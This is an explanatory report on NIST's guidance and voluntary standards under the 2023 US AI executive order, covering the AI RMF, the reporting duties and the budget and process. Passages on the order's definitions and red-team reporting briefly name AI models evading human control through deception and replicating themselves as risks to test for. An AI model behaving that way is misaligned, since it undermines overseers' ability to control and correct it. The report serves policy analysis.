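# NIST guidance and voluntary standards under the 2023 US executive order on AI

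## NIST and voluntary standards before the 2023 order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set federal policy on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe and trustworthy. An executive order instructs federal agencies but gives them no powers over private companies beyond those in existing law. Biden assigned much of the order's technical safety work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that writes guidance and cannot regulate. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for AI law. By then NIST had published its main guidance documents, which companies could follow or ignore.

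Voluntary standards are a form of what lawyers call soft law, meaning norms that set expectations but that no authority can directly enforce. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, a company that follows certain official standards is legally presumed to comply with the law. The American approach predates the 2023 order. Two presidential orders on cybersecurity, from 2013 and 2021, had already directed NIST to write voluntary guidance that other parts of the government then adopted.

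### What NIST can and cannot do

NIST is a measurement laboratory that was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988, according to IEEE's *NIST*. Its staff work on atomic clocks, computer chips and the electric power grid, among other things. NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency whose mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. It cannot make rules for private companies, inspect their premises or fine them. The functions Congress gave it in the U.S. Code include helping industry to improve quality and modernise manufacturing, advising government and industry on technical problems, and working with companies, states and foreign governments on voluntary standards.

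Federal agencies' own computers are a partial exception. Under another section of the U.S. Code, NIST develops standards that all agencies use to sort their information systems, except national security systems, by the level of security they need. A NIST document binds a company only after a body with legal power adopts it, such as a regulator, a state legislature or an agency that writes it into a purchasing contract.

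### Guidelines, frameworks, profiles and standards

NIST's publications on AI include guidelines, frameworks and profiles. A guideline recommends practices for a particular task, such as testing a model. A framework is broader and sets out the results an organisation should achieve, but lets it choose the methods. A profile applies a framework to one setting, such as hiring or fair housing, or to a technology that many sectors share, such as large language models. NIST writes all of these itself and can revise or withdraw them.

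A voluntary consensus standard comes from somewhere else, usually a private standards body whose members negotiate the text. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), a policy document from the White House budget office (OMB), lists five attributes that the process must have:

- openness to all interested parties
- balance, so that no single interest dominates
- due process, including adequate notice and time to review drafts
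- an impartial appeals process
- consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity

OMB's definition of a voluntary consensus standard also requires clear rules on licensing any patented technology the standard includes. NIST's frameworks do not meet this definition, no matter how many people comment on the drafts, because NIST decides the final text and nobody can appeal. They do not fit OMB's opposite category either, the "government-unique standard", which the government develops specifically for its own use.

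Section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* provides that all federal agencies "shall use" technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency may depart from this where such standards would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical", but its head must explain the reasons to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reports the explanations to Congress each year. Congress based the Act on policy already in OMB's Circular A-119. The circular's 2016 revision explains how agencies should apply the duty, which is fairly loose, since an agency may reject a consensus standard if it judges that another would serve its needs better.

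Both instruments bind only agencies, but they can also affect companies. Under the circular, an agency "uses" a standard when it incorporates the text into a regulation or a purchase. A supplier may then have to meet a specification written for voluntary use.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

In February 2013 President Barack Obama ordered NIST to lead work on a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and banks. NIST published the first version in February 2014. Congress made the role permanent with the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014, and the U.S. Code (2021) now directs NIST to support a "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led" set of standards and practices for this purpose. The framework remained voluntary for companies, but in May 2017 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency head to use it to manage the agency's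 own cyber risk.

Nobody knows how many companies adopted the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. In 2018, 2020 and 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the agencies responsible for 16 sectors of critical infrastructure. None of them had measured adoption in 2018, according to i360Gov's *Agencies Haven’t Gauged Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Thoroughly, Says GAO*. The 16 coordinating councils, through which each sector deals with the government, had no measures either, because they generally do not collect such information from companies. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that year made nine recommendations that the agencies develop ways to measure adoption.

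Two years later, GAO interviewed 12 organisations from six sectors and reported that all of them used the framework in full or in part. This is weak evidence about other organisations, because GAO selected the 12, and an organisation that agrees to discuss a framework with auditors is probably more likely than most to use it.

GAO found that by February 2022, eight years after NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework, agencies had measured adoption in 3 of the 16 sectors and identified improvements in 2. The most concrete result came from the Environmental Protection Agency, which found a 32% increase in the use of recommended security controls at 146 water utilities. The United States has tens of thousands of water systems, however, and greater use of controls does not show that fewer attacks succeeded. Insurance Journal's *Most Critical Infrastructure Sectors Haven’t Adopted NIST Cybersecurity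 Framework* (2022) reported that officials could name no improvements in 11 sectors, but its headline overstates GAO's findings. The 2022 edition of GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* found that the responsible agencies had not determined adoption for most sectors, and that most of these agencies had not carried out GAO's earlier recommendations. Many companies may have been using the framework, but the government had no reliable way to tell and so could not show whether it had worked.

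### The Secure Software Development Framework

The second precedent, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), got its force from government purchasing. It started in 2020 as a white paper that collected existing advice on writing software with fewer security flaws. Late that year, investigators discovered that hackers had slipped malicious code into updates of SolarWinds network software, which many federal agencies used. Biden responded in May 2021 with an order on cybersecurity that, among other things, told NIST to issue guidance on software supply chain security. NIST revised the SSDF to fit the order, and version 1.1 matched the relevant clauses to practices in the framework.

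NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page sorts the practices into four groups: prepare the organisation, protect the software from tampering, produce well-secured software, and respond to vulnerabilities. Each practice consists of tasks, examples of how to carry them out, and references to established documents. Version 1.1 added task PS.3.2, which is to collect and share provenance data for every component of a software release so that a buyer can see where the parts came from. The examples are optional, and NIST intended the framework as a starting point for organisations to adapt, not as a checklist.

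In September 2022, OMB made NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) the basis for a condition of sale, telling agencies to obtain written attestations from their software producers that they followed NIST's secure development practices. The full SSDF is adaptable and lacks definite statements that a supplier can affirm or decline to affirm, so the government's attestation form covered a smaller set of practices. Suppliers attested on their own word, normally without an outside inspection. Even so, companies that wanted federal customers now had a commercial reason to follow the guidance, and a false statement to the government carried legal risk. NIST's own powers had not changed. In the 2023 AI order, Biden directed NIST to extend the SSDF to the development of AI models.

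### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's general guidance on AI also predates the order. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, Congress gave NIST two years to work with other public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". By law, the framework had to include common definitions of properties such as safety, robustness and fairness, methods for assessing how trustworthy a system is, and case studies. Congress also barred NIST from requiring the use of specific technology products.

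The drafting took 18 months. NIST's project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a public request for information on 29 July 2021, a concept paper that December, drafts for comment in March and August 2022, and the final text on 26 January 2023, a few weeks past the two-year mark. NIST also held three workshops during this period.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The framework's core is a set of 72 short statements, called subcategories, grouped under four functions. Each subcategory describes a result for the organisation to achieve.

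| Function | What the organisation does | Subcategories | One of them, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a culture for handling risk | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk |
| Map | Establishes what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm | 18 | The likelihood and size of each impact are on record |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system for the risks it has mapped | 22 | Test sets, metrics and tools are on record |
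| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks and plans for incidents | 13 | Someone has the means and the duty to switch off a misbehaving system |

The Govern function applies across the other three. NIST expects most users to put it in place first and then move to Map, but they may take the functions in any order and use only some of the subcategories.

The main entry on safety, MEASURE 2.6, shows how the functions connect. To meet it, an organisation regularly evaluates the system for the safety risks it identified under map. Before deployment, it must also demonstrate that the system is safe and can fail safely when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge, and that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is what remains after the organisation applies its safeguards. The tolerance comes from MAP 1.5, which reads in full: "Organizational risk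 tolerances are determined and documented."

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that can explain how to exploit software flaws. Under the map function, the company lists misuse by criminals as a risk and records how much of that risk it will accept. Under measure, it chooses a test, perhaps the share of malicious requests that the chatbot answers, and compares the result with its limit. Under manage, it adds safeguards, abandons the product or accepts the remaining risk, which NIST lists as a possible response. A rival with an identical chatbot could satisfy the same entry with a limit ten times as high.

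The AI RMF contains no risk thresholds. NIST states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and leaves both the metrics and their cut-off values to human judgement, because acceptable risk depends heavily on the use and the setting. That reasoning is easy to accept for a tool that one employer uses to sort job applications, but harder to accept for a general model used by millions, where strangers bear much of the risk and had no part in setting the tolerance. NIST comes closest to a fixed limit when it advises that development and deployment should cease where risks are unacceptable, for instance where "catastrophic risks are present". It does not say how to measure such risks, and the developer decides whether the description applies.

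NIST requires no particular test either. It wrote that experts had not yet agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and an organisation can satisfy the MEASURE 1.1 subcategory by documenting the risks it will not or cannot measure. Reviewers may be the company's own staff if they were not front-line developers of the system. There is no certification. Because users can pick among the subcategories, a customer learns little from a company's claim to follow the AI RMF until the company explains which parts it applied and what limits it chose.

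Andrew Burt, co-founder of the law firm BNH.ai, told the news site Datanami in the week of the framework's release that he expected it to set the standard and that being voluntary was part of its advantage (AIwire, 2023). NIST was more cautious. It warned that using the AI RMF alone would not give organisations the right incentives, left the evaluation of its effectiveness to future work, and planned a formal review no later than 2028. Nine months after the release, Biden ordered a companion to the framework for generative AI and gave NIST 270 days to produce it, about half the time that the original had taken.

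## What the order asked of NIST and where it attached legal duties

The main instructions to NIST are in section 4.1(a) of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Formally they went to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director" of NIST, and everything in the section was due within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. The section gave NIST no power over companies, but Biden intended some of the resulting guidance to become binding. Elsewhere he told the Commerce Department to collect from AI developers the results of safety tests based on NIST's guidance. He also told other agencies to work towards making guidelines based on the AI RMF mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure. Trump revoked the order about a month after the work on the infrastructure mandate was due, and before the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule.

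### The tasks in section 4.1(a)

Under clause (i), NIST had to establish guidelines and best practices for safe, secure and trustworthy AI "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". NIST's own documents are not consensus standards, but private standards bodies can use them as a starting point. The clause has three parts:

- (A) a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic text, images, video or other content
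- (B) a companion to the SSDF that adds secure development practices for generative AI and for "dual-use foundation models"
- (C) an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity

NIST only had to launch the initiative in part (C) by July 2024. Biden set no date for a finished benchmark.

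Clause (ii) required NIST to write guidelines, including procedures, that would enable developers to run red-teaming tests. AI in national security systems was exempt. The order defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Dedicated teams usually do this by attacking the system as an adversary would, looking for harmful outputs, unexpected behaviour or ways to misuse it. NIST also had to write or coordinate guidelines for assessing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models, and to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to develop testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous and repeatable testing.

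Clause (ii) did not direct NIST to test any company's model. Section 4.1(b) directed the Department of Energy to build tools to evaluate whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. The department had 270 days to draw up a plan and, as far as the law and its budget allowed, carry it out.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks,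 and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

### All of NIST's tasks and their results

NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* page lists nine responsibilities, including two that Biden had assigned to the Secretary of Commerce without naming NIST. NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110*, a fact sheet dated 9 October 2024, describes the state of the work about three months before the order was revoked. The table also includes tasks from the order that are not on NIST's list.

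| Task and section of the order | Deadline | Result | Status on 9 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion to the AI RMF, 4.1(a)(i)(A) | 26 July 2024 | GenAI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Final |
| Companion to the SSDF, 4.1(a)(i)(B) | 26 July 2024 | Secure development practices for generative AI and dual-use models (SP 800-218A) | Final |
| Initiative on evaluation guidance and benchmarks, 4.1(a)(i)(C) | 26 July 2024, to launch | No document on the fact sheet | Not stated |
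| Red-teaming guidelines, including guidelines on dual-use models, 4.1(a)(ii) | 26 July 2024 | Guidelines on managing misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1) | First public draft |
| Testbeds, 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | 26 July 2024 | None on the fact sheet | Not stated |
| Specifications and best practices for screening orders of synthetic nucleic acids such as DNA, 4.4(b)(ii) | 27 April 2024, to start | Work with outside experts and companies on standards | Under way |
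| Report on labelling, tracing and detecting synthetic content, 4.5(a) | 26 June 2024 | Memo from the Secretary of Commerce to the White House | Memo written, detailed report nearly final |
| Guidance on the same subject, 4.5(b) | 180 days after the report | None on the fact sheet | Not stated |
| Guidelines for agencies on evaluating differential privacy, a mathematical protection for personal data, 9(b) | 29 October 2024 | Guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees | First public draft, final version "due out soon" |
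| Tools to help agencies manage risks from their own AI, 10.1(d)(i) | 90 days after OMB's guidance to agencies | None on the fact sheet | Not stated |
| Plan for global engagement on AI standards, 11(b)(i) | 26 July 2024 | The plan (NIST AI 100-5) | Final |
| Report to the president on carrying out that plan, 11(b)(ii) | 180 days after the plan | None on the fact sheet | Not stated |
| Playbook on AI in global development, led by the State Department and the US Agency for International Development, 11(c)(i) | 29 October 2024 | None on the fact sheet | Not stated |

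NIST did not match its documents to clauses of the order, so the red-teaming row is approximate. The draft on misuse risk is the closest fit.

The order linked a few of these tasks to federal grants or purchasing, which gave the government some leverage. For example, agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require, as a condition of their grants, that researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a White House screening framework. NIST was to work with industry on the technical details of screening. Biden also asked the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider amending them in light of the guidance on synthetic content. Neither measure concerned how companies build or test their most capable models.

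### Compulsory reports from developers

Section 4.2(a) was the only part of the order that tied NIST's guidance to a duty on AI developers. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing or intended to develop dual-use foundation models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to study whether American industry can supply the national defence.

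Companies had to report on their training activities and how they protected them. They also had to state who held the model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs, and how the holders kept them secure. Finally, under section 4.2(a)(i)(C), they had to submit the results of red-team testing "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects:

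- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself

They also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives.

The wording leaves it unclear whether a company had to run any tests. It could mean that a company had to run the tests NIST recommended and report the results, or only that it had to report results it already had. The interim list supports the narrower reading, because it covers testing "that the company has conducted". Under that reading, a company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have had no results to report on that subject. NIST's guidance could still have made the reports more useful,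 since the government can compare two companies' results only if their tests are similar.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the finished model can do, so nobody can tell whether a planned model will meet it. Biden therefore set thresholds based on computing power, which applied until the Commerce Department set its own. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or 10²³ if developers trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster whose theoretical maximum for AI training reached 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

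The Commerce Department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveys industries that matter for defence. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the bureau sent a survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey was mandatory, according to the bureau's proposed rule of September 2024. The government therefore required some disclosure three months before NIST released four drafts for comment under the order.

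### The proposed reporting rule and its fate

The bureau published its proposal in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. It would have replaced the single survey with continuous reporting:

1. Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it had under way or planned within six months.
2. The bureau would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
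3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop.

The bureau kept the order's threshold for general models and left biological models to a separate survey. It counted fine-tuning as training. For clusters, it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that responding would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

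The proposal had already dropped the order's explicit link to NIST. The bureau's questions would have covered a model's performance "in relevant AI red-team testing", but they left out the order's next words, about NIST's guidance. The bureau's summary of the order also omitted those words, and the bureau gave no reason. The listed topics were a minimum, so the bureau could still have asked companies whether they had followed NIST's guidance. But under the proposed text, a company could have answered with results from tests of its own design, and the bureau would have had no stated benchmark for judging whether those tests were good enough.

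The proposed rule would have required disclosure and very little else. A developer that found its new model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon would have had to report the result and describe its safeguards when the Bureau of Industry and Security asked. The rule would not have required the developer to improve the safeguards, delay the release or stop training. The bureau's press release for the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the information vital for ensuring that the technology meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the rule contained no such standards.

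The public would not have seen the reports either. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. The restriction protected trade secrets and details of security weaknesses, and probably made companies more willing to answer frankly. It also meant that customers and outside researchers could not have used the reports to pressure a careless developer.

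Even so, the reports could have helped officials respond to dangers that only developers might otherwise have known about. Officials would have learned of large training runs up to six months ahead and of any dangerous capabilities that developers had found. The bureau said it needed this information partly to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state actors using such models to develop weapons.

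Comments closed on 11 October 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest American business lobby, argued that the bureau had not justified quarterly reporting and asked for annual reports instead. Annual reporting would have reduced paperwork, but a company might have planned, trained and released a model between reports.

The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Trump revoked the order two months later. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the revocation halted both the proposed rulemaking and the requirement to submit safety test results. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) described the halt as immediate. The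 revocation cancelled Biden's instruction to use the Defense Production Act to impose these requirements, but left the Act itself unchanged.

### The plan to mandate guidelines for critical infrastructure

In section 4.3(a), Biden set out a way to turn the AI RMF into rules about conduct. Clause (iii) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to incorporate the framework "as appropriate" into safety and security guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Under clause (iv), the national security adviser and the director of OMB then had 240 days to coordinate work by the agencies that oversee that infrastructure. Those agencies were to take steps toward mandating the guidelines, or appropriate parts of them, through regulation or other action.

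The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished the guidelines on time. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates them to 26 April 2024. They cover attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how organisations design or install AI. In its announcement, DHS (2024) described a four-part strategy that owners "can consider". The parts are the four functions of NIST's AI RMF. Under the map function, for example, operators should understand how they use AI and what risks this creates, according to ADMIN Magazine's *DHS Releases New Guidelines for Securing Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

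A regulator could not simply have copied the DHS guidelines into law. Suppose a water utility uses AI to control its pumps. If a rule required it to "understand" its risks, the utility might produce a thorough engineering study or a one-page memo, and an inspector would have no clear grounds for rejecting the memo. To make the guidelines enforceable, the regulator would have had to decide what the study must contain, which tests the utility must run and what results were acceptable. DHS had left such choices to operators. The guidelines, as quoted in Industrial Cyber's *MITIGATING AI RISK*, describe the risks as highly contextual and tell operators to consider their own circumstances.

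Procedures, such as keeping a written risk assessment or naming a person responsible for AI safety, would have been the easiest parts to mandate. They would have gone further than the reporting rule because an operator would have had to change how it worked. But agencies could have imposed them only where Congress had already given them the power to do so. Biden merely encouraged independent regulators, including the commissions that oversee nuclear plants and interstate electricity transmission, to consider similar mandates.

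Mandatory guidelines would also have had little direct effect on companies that develop the most capable models, because the guidelines covered how owners and operators of infrastructure use AI. An electricity company might have had to test a chatbot before connecting it to its control room, and might have demanded information from the developer as a condition of buying it. The developer could still have trained the model and released it to everyone else without following the guidelines.

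In late 2024, DHS issued a second document, the "Roles and Responsibilities Framework", which consisted of recommendations. It covered cloud providers and AI developers as well as infrastructure operators, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The framework grew out of an advisory board that Biden had created in the same section of the order.

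The 240-day period for the work on a mandate ended on 22 December 2024, and Trump revoked the order 29 days later. Agencies kept whatever powers Congress had given them over infrastructure, but no longer had a presidential instruction to use them to make the guidelines binding.

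## NIST's money, staff and process under the 270-day deadline

NIST published its main documents on 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline, although Congress had cut its research budget that spring. Congress gave it no extra money for the order, so NIST took $10 million from existing programmes to launch an AI Safety Institute. It consulted widely, and more than 2,000 people volunteered for one working group. But the public had only 34 days to comment on the drafts, and NIST decided the final wording itself.

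### The budget

The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, but Congress did not pass NIST's 2024 budget until March, more than four months after Biden signed the order. Until then, NIST operated under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps an agency running but generally bars it from starting new projects. In February, NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a panel of outside advisers, discussed whether NIST could carry out its tasks under those terms, according to NIST's *Minutes of the Wednesday, February 14, 2024 Webinar Meeting* (2024).

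NIST's final budget was $1.46 billion, nearly 12% less than in 2023, according to FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases*. NIST had requested $1.63 billion, according to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024). The final budget included about $300 million in earmarks, which NIST can't spend itself and only passes on to projects that members of Congress choose in their own districts. Without the earmarks, NIST's budget fell 8% to $1.16 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics.

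Congress cut both the account that funds NIST's research, including its AI work, and the one that funds its buildings. The figures below come from FedScoop and from NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, June 11, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024).

| Part of the budget | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research account, without earmarks | $890 million | $857 million |
| Earmarks in the research account | $62 million | $222 million |
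| Construction and repairs | $130 million | $88 million |

Including earmarks, the research account grew by 13%, but NIST's own programmes lost $33 million. A Democratic staffer on the House Science Committee told FedScoop that Congress had never cut these programmes before. A Republican Senate aide pointed out that they had received a large increase in 2023 and still had more than in 2022. The cut came just as Biden was adding to NIST's work.

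In January 2024, two Republican and two Democratic senators asked for $10 million to set up the institute, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Six House members asked for an additional $10 million the next month, according to Rep. Haley Stevens's office's *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Congress instead let NIST spend up to $10 million of the money it already had, about 1.2% of the research account. The Democratic staffer warned that NIST might have to cut other research to pay for the institute.

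For fiscal year 2025, Biden requested another $41.7 million for the institute and the order's other AI work. In April 2024, more than 80 organisations, companies and universities urged Congress to grant NIST's AI request in full, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). The organisers included the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and BSA, a trade group for software companies. BSA's support suggests that at least some companies wanted NIST to do this work, perhaps because they preferred voluntary guidance to regulation.

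Congress had still not agreed on a 2025 budget when Trump revoked the order in January. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another organiser of the letter, argued in its memo *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) that NIST "cannot execute its new responsibilities without appropriate funding". That claim is too strong for guidance, since NIST had already published most of the documents due in July 2024. It is more convincing for model testing, which needs specialists and computing power for as long as companies keep releasing models.

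### Staff and buildings

NIST had about 3,400 employees in late 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Most of its work had nothing to do with AI. It was also running the government's semiconductor programme, which had $39 billion in incentives for manufacturers and $11 billion for research. NIST's press office declined to answer questions for *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024), a Government Executive article about the agency's capacity.

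In February 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the advisory committee that about a third of the 270 days had passed (it was 107 days, or about 40%) and that NIST was focused on finishing on time. The committee discussed the order's demands on staff and the need for special hiring powers to recruit experts more quickly. By June, NIST had received such powers and was starting to use them. Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, said at the June meeting that most of the order's tasks were due on 26 July but some would run into January 2025.

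Other NIST officials worried about the work AI was competing with. James Olthoff, NIST's chief metrologist, or head of measurement science, told the committee in June that 60% of calibration staff, who check the accuracy of other laboratories' instruments, were eligible for retirement. NIST also took twice as long per calibration as it had five years earlier. Olthoff argued that newer programmes such as AI could succeed only if this core work remained strong. The decline had begun well before the order, but it helps explain why moving even $10 million was sensitive.

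NIST's buildings were in poor condition. Its two main campuses, in Maryland and Colorado, date largely from the 1950s and 1960s, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*. The National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023) found that 63% of research facilities on the two campuses failed the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. In February 2023, a member of the assessment panel put the backlog of overdue repairs at $834 million. By June 2024, NIST's own estimate was about $1.1 billion.

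The National Academies recommended spending $420 million to $550 million a year for 12 years on construction and repairs at NIST. Congress provided $88 million for 2024, and NIST needed about $55 million of that for recurring annual costs.

The poor condition of NIST's campuses probably made the AI work harder, though a leaking roof does less harm to a team writing guidance than to an experiment with atomic clocks. NIST needed about $95 million in upgrades to its computer infrastructure, and the advisory committee discussed how outdated facilities made it difficult to keep staff.

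### The AI Safety Institute and its consortium

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute shortly after Biden signed the order, which does not mention the institute. By February 2024, Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director and Tabassi was its chief technology officer.

Kelly told the advisory committee in June that the institute would test AI models directly and tell developers where they might need more safeguards before release. It would also write guidance for company and independent testers. She said the institute planned to keep companies from deploying the most advanced models with dangerous capabilities. But it had no power to block a release, so the plan depended on developers giving it access to their models and acting on its advice.

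The institute also ran a consortium of outside organisations. NIST invited letters of interest in November 2023 and received more than 600. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members, and by June it had more than 280. Members joined working groups on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating capabilities, red-teaming, and safety and security.

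NIST also planned to fund AI safety research by outside groups, which worried members of the House Science Committee. On 14 December 2023, the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and four subcommittee leaders wrote to Locascio. They argued that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from criticism by subject experts, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. The members wanted NIST to award grants transparently and hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. They also asked for a briefing on how the institute would use its money.

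The letter was a warning about future grants and did not accuse NIST of misusing money. Two months later, NIST's advisers discussed whether RAND, a research organisation, might become a partner on technical AI questions. The minutes record no decision.

The six members also wrote that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right" and that a good set of tests for language models could take years to develop. The order partly allowed for this by requiring NIST only to launch an evaluation initiative by July 2024. By June, NIST had announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme to examine models through laboratory tests, red-teaming and trials with users. The members' objection applied more strongly to the red-teaming guidelines, which were due in full on 26 July even though researchers had not settled how to measure many of the dangers.

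### From the first request to the final texts

When Biden signed the order, NIST already had the AI RMF and a public working group on generative AI. The later steps overlapped, and NIST gathered views on several documents at once.

| Date | Step | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | NIST forms the public working group on generative AI | More than 2,000 volunteers |
| December 2023 | NIST requests information from the public for its work under the order | More than 200 organisations and individuals respond by 2 February |
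| January 2024 | Workshop on extending the SSDF to AI | 600 people from industry, universities and government |
| 8 February 2024 | Raimondo launches the consortium | More than 200 members |
| 29 April 2024 | NIST releases four drafts | Open to anyone |
| 2 June 2024 | Comments close | |
| 26 July 2024 | NIST publishes the final GenAI Profile, SSDF companion and standards plan | |

The fourth of the April drafts, on synthetic content, was still not final in October. On 26 July, NIST also released the first public draft of its misuse-risk guidelines, so outsiders had not yet been able to comment on it when the order's deadline passed.

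NIST spent 182 of the 270 days preparing the April drafts. It then gave the public 34 days to comment and used the remaining 54 to read the comments, revise the texts and publish them. An organisation that wanted to respond to all four drafts had little more than a week for each. Large companies could assign several people to the task, but a small charity or a university researcher probably had to choose which drafts to comment on.

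NIST had more time for its other work. The AI RMF took 18 months and went through two full drafts. NIST released a draft on differential privacy in December 2023 and planned to finish it in late 2024. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) typically takes about three years to produce a standard.

The lack of a second draft in 2024 may have mattered more than the short comment period. The second draft of the AI RMF had let commenters see whether NIST had accepted their suggestions and object to anything new. The 2024 commenters first saw NIST's changes in the final documents.

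By NIST's count, the GenAI Profile went from more than 400 suggested actions in the April draft to just over 200 in the July version. These totals don't show whose comments NIST followed, or whether it cut duplicates or demanding measures. An agency that makes a binding regulation must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the regulation down if it does not. NIST had no such duty because it was writing guidance.

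### Consultation and consensus

NIST consulted people without asking them to reach agreement, so the number of participants does not show that there was consensus. About 600 people attended the January workshop for the SSDF companion, but the draft had six authors, according to *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). Four worked for NIST, one for the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and one for a private consultancy. Participants could object to a recommendation by email but had no vote on it.

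Opponents have more leverage in a standards body. ISO's national members vote on a draft standard, and enough votes against it can block publication. The committee usually has to address serious objections before the vote, which is one reason the process takes years. Approval is therefore some evidence that the participants can accept the standard. There is no comparable evidence for the GenAI Profile, even though more people may have contributed to it than to most ISO standards.

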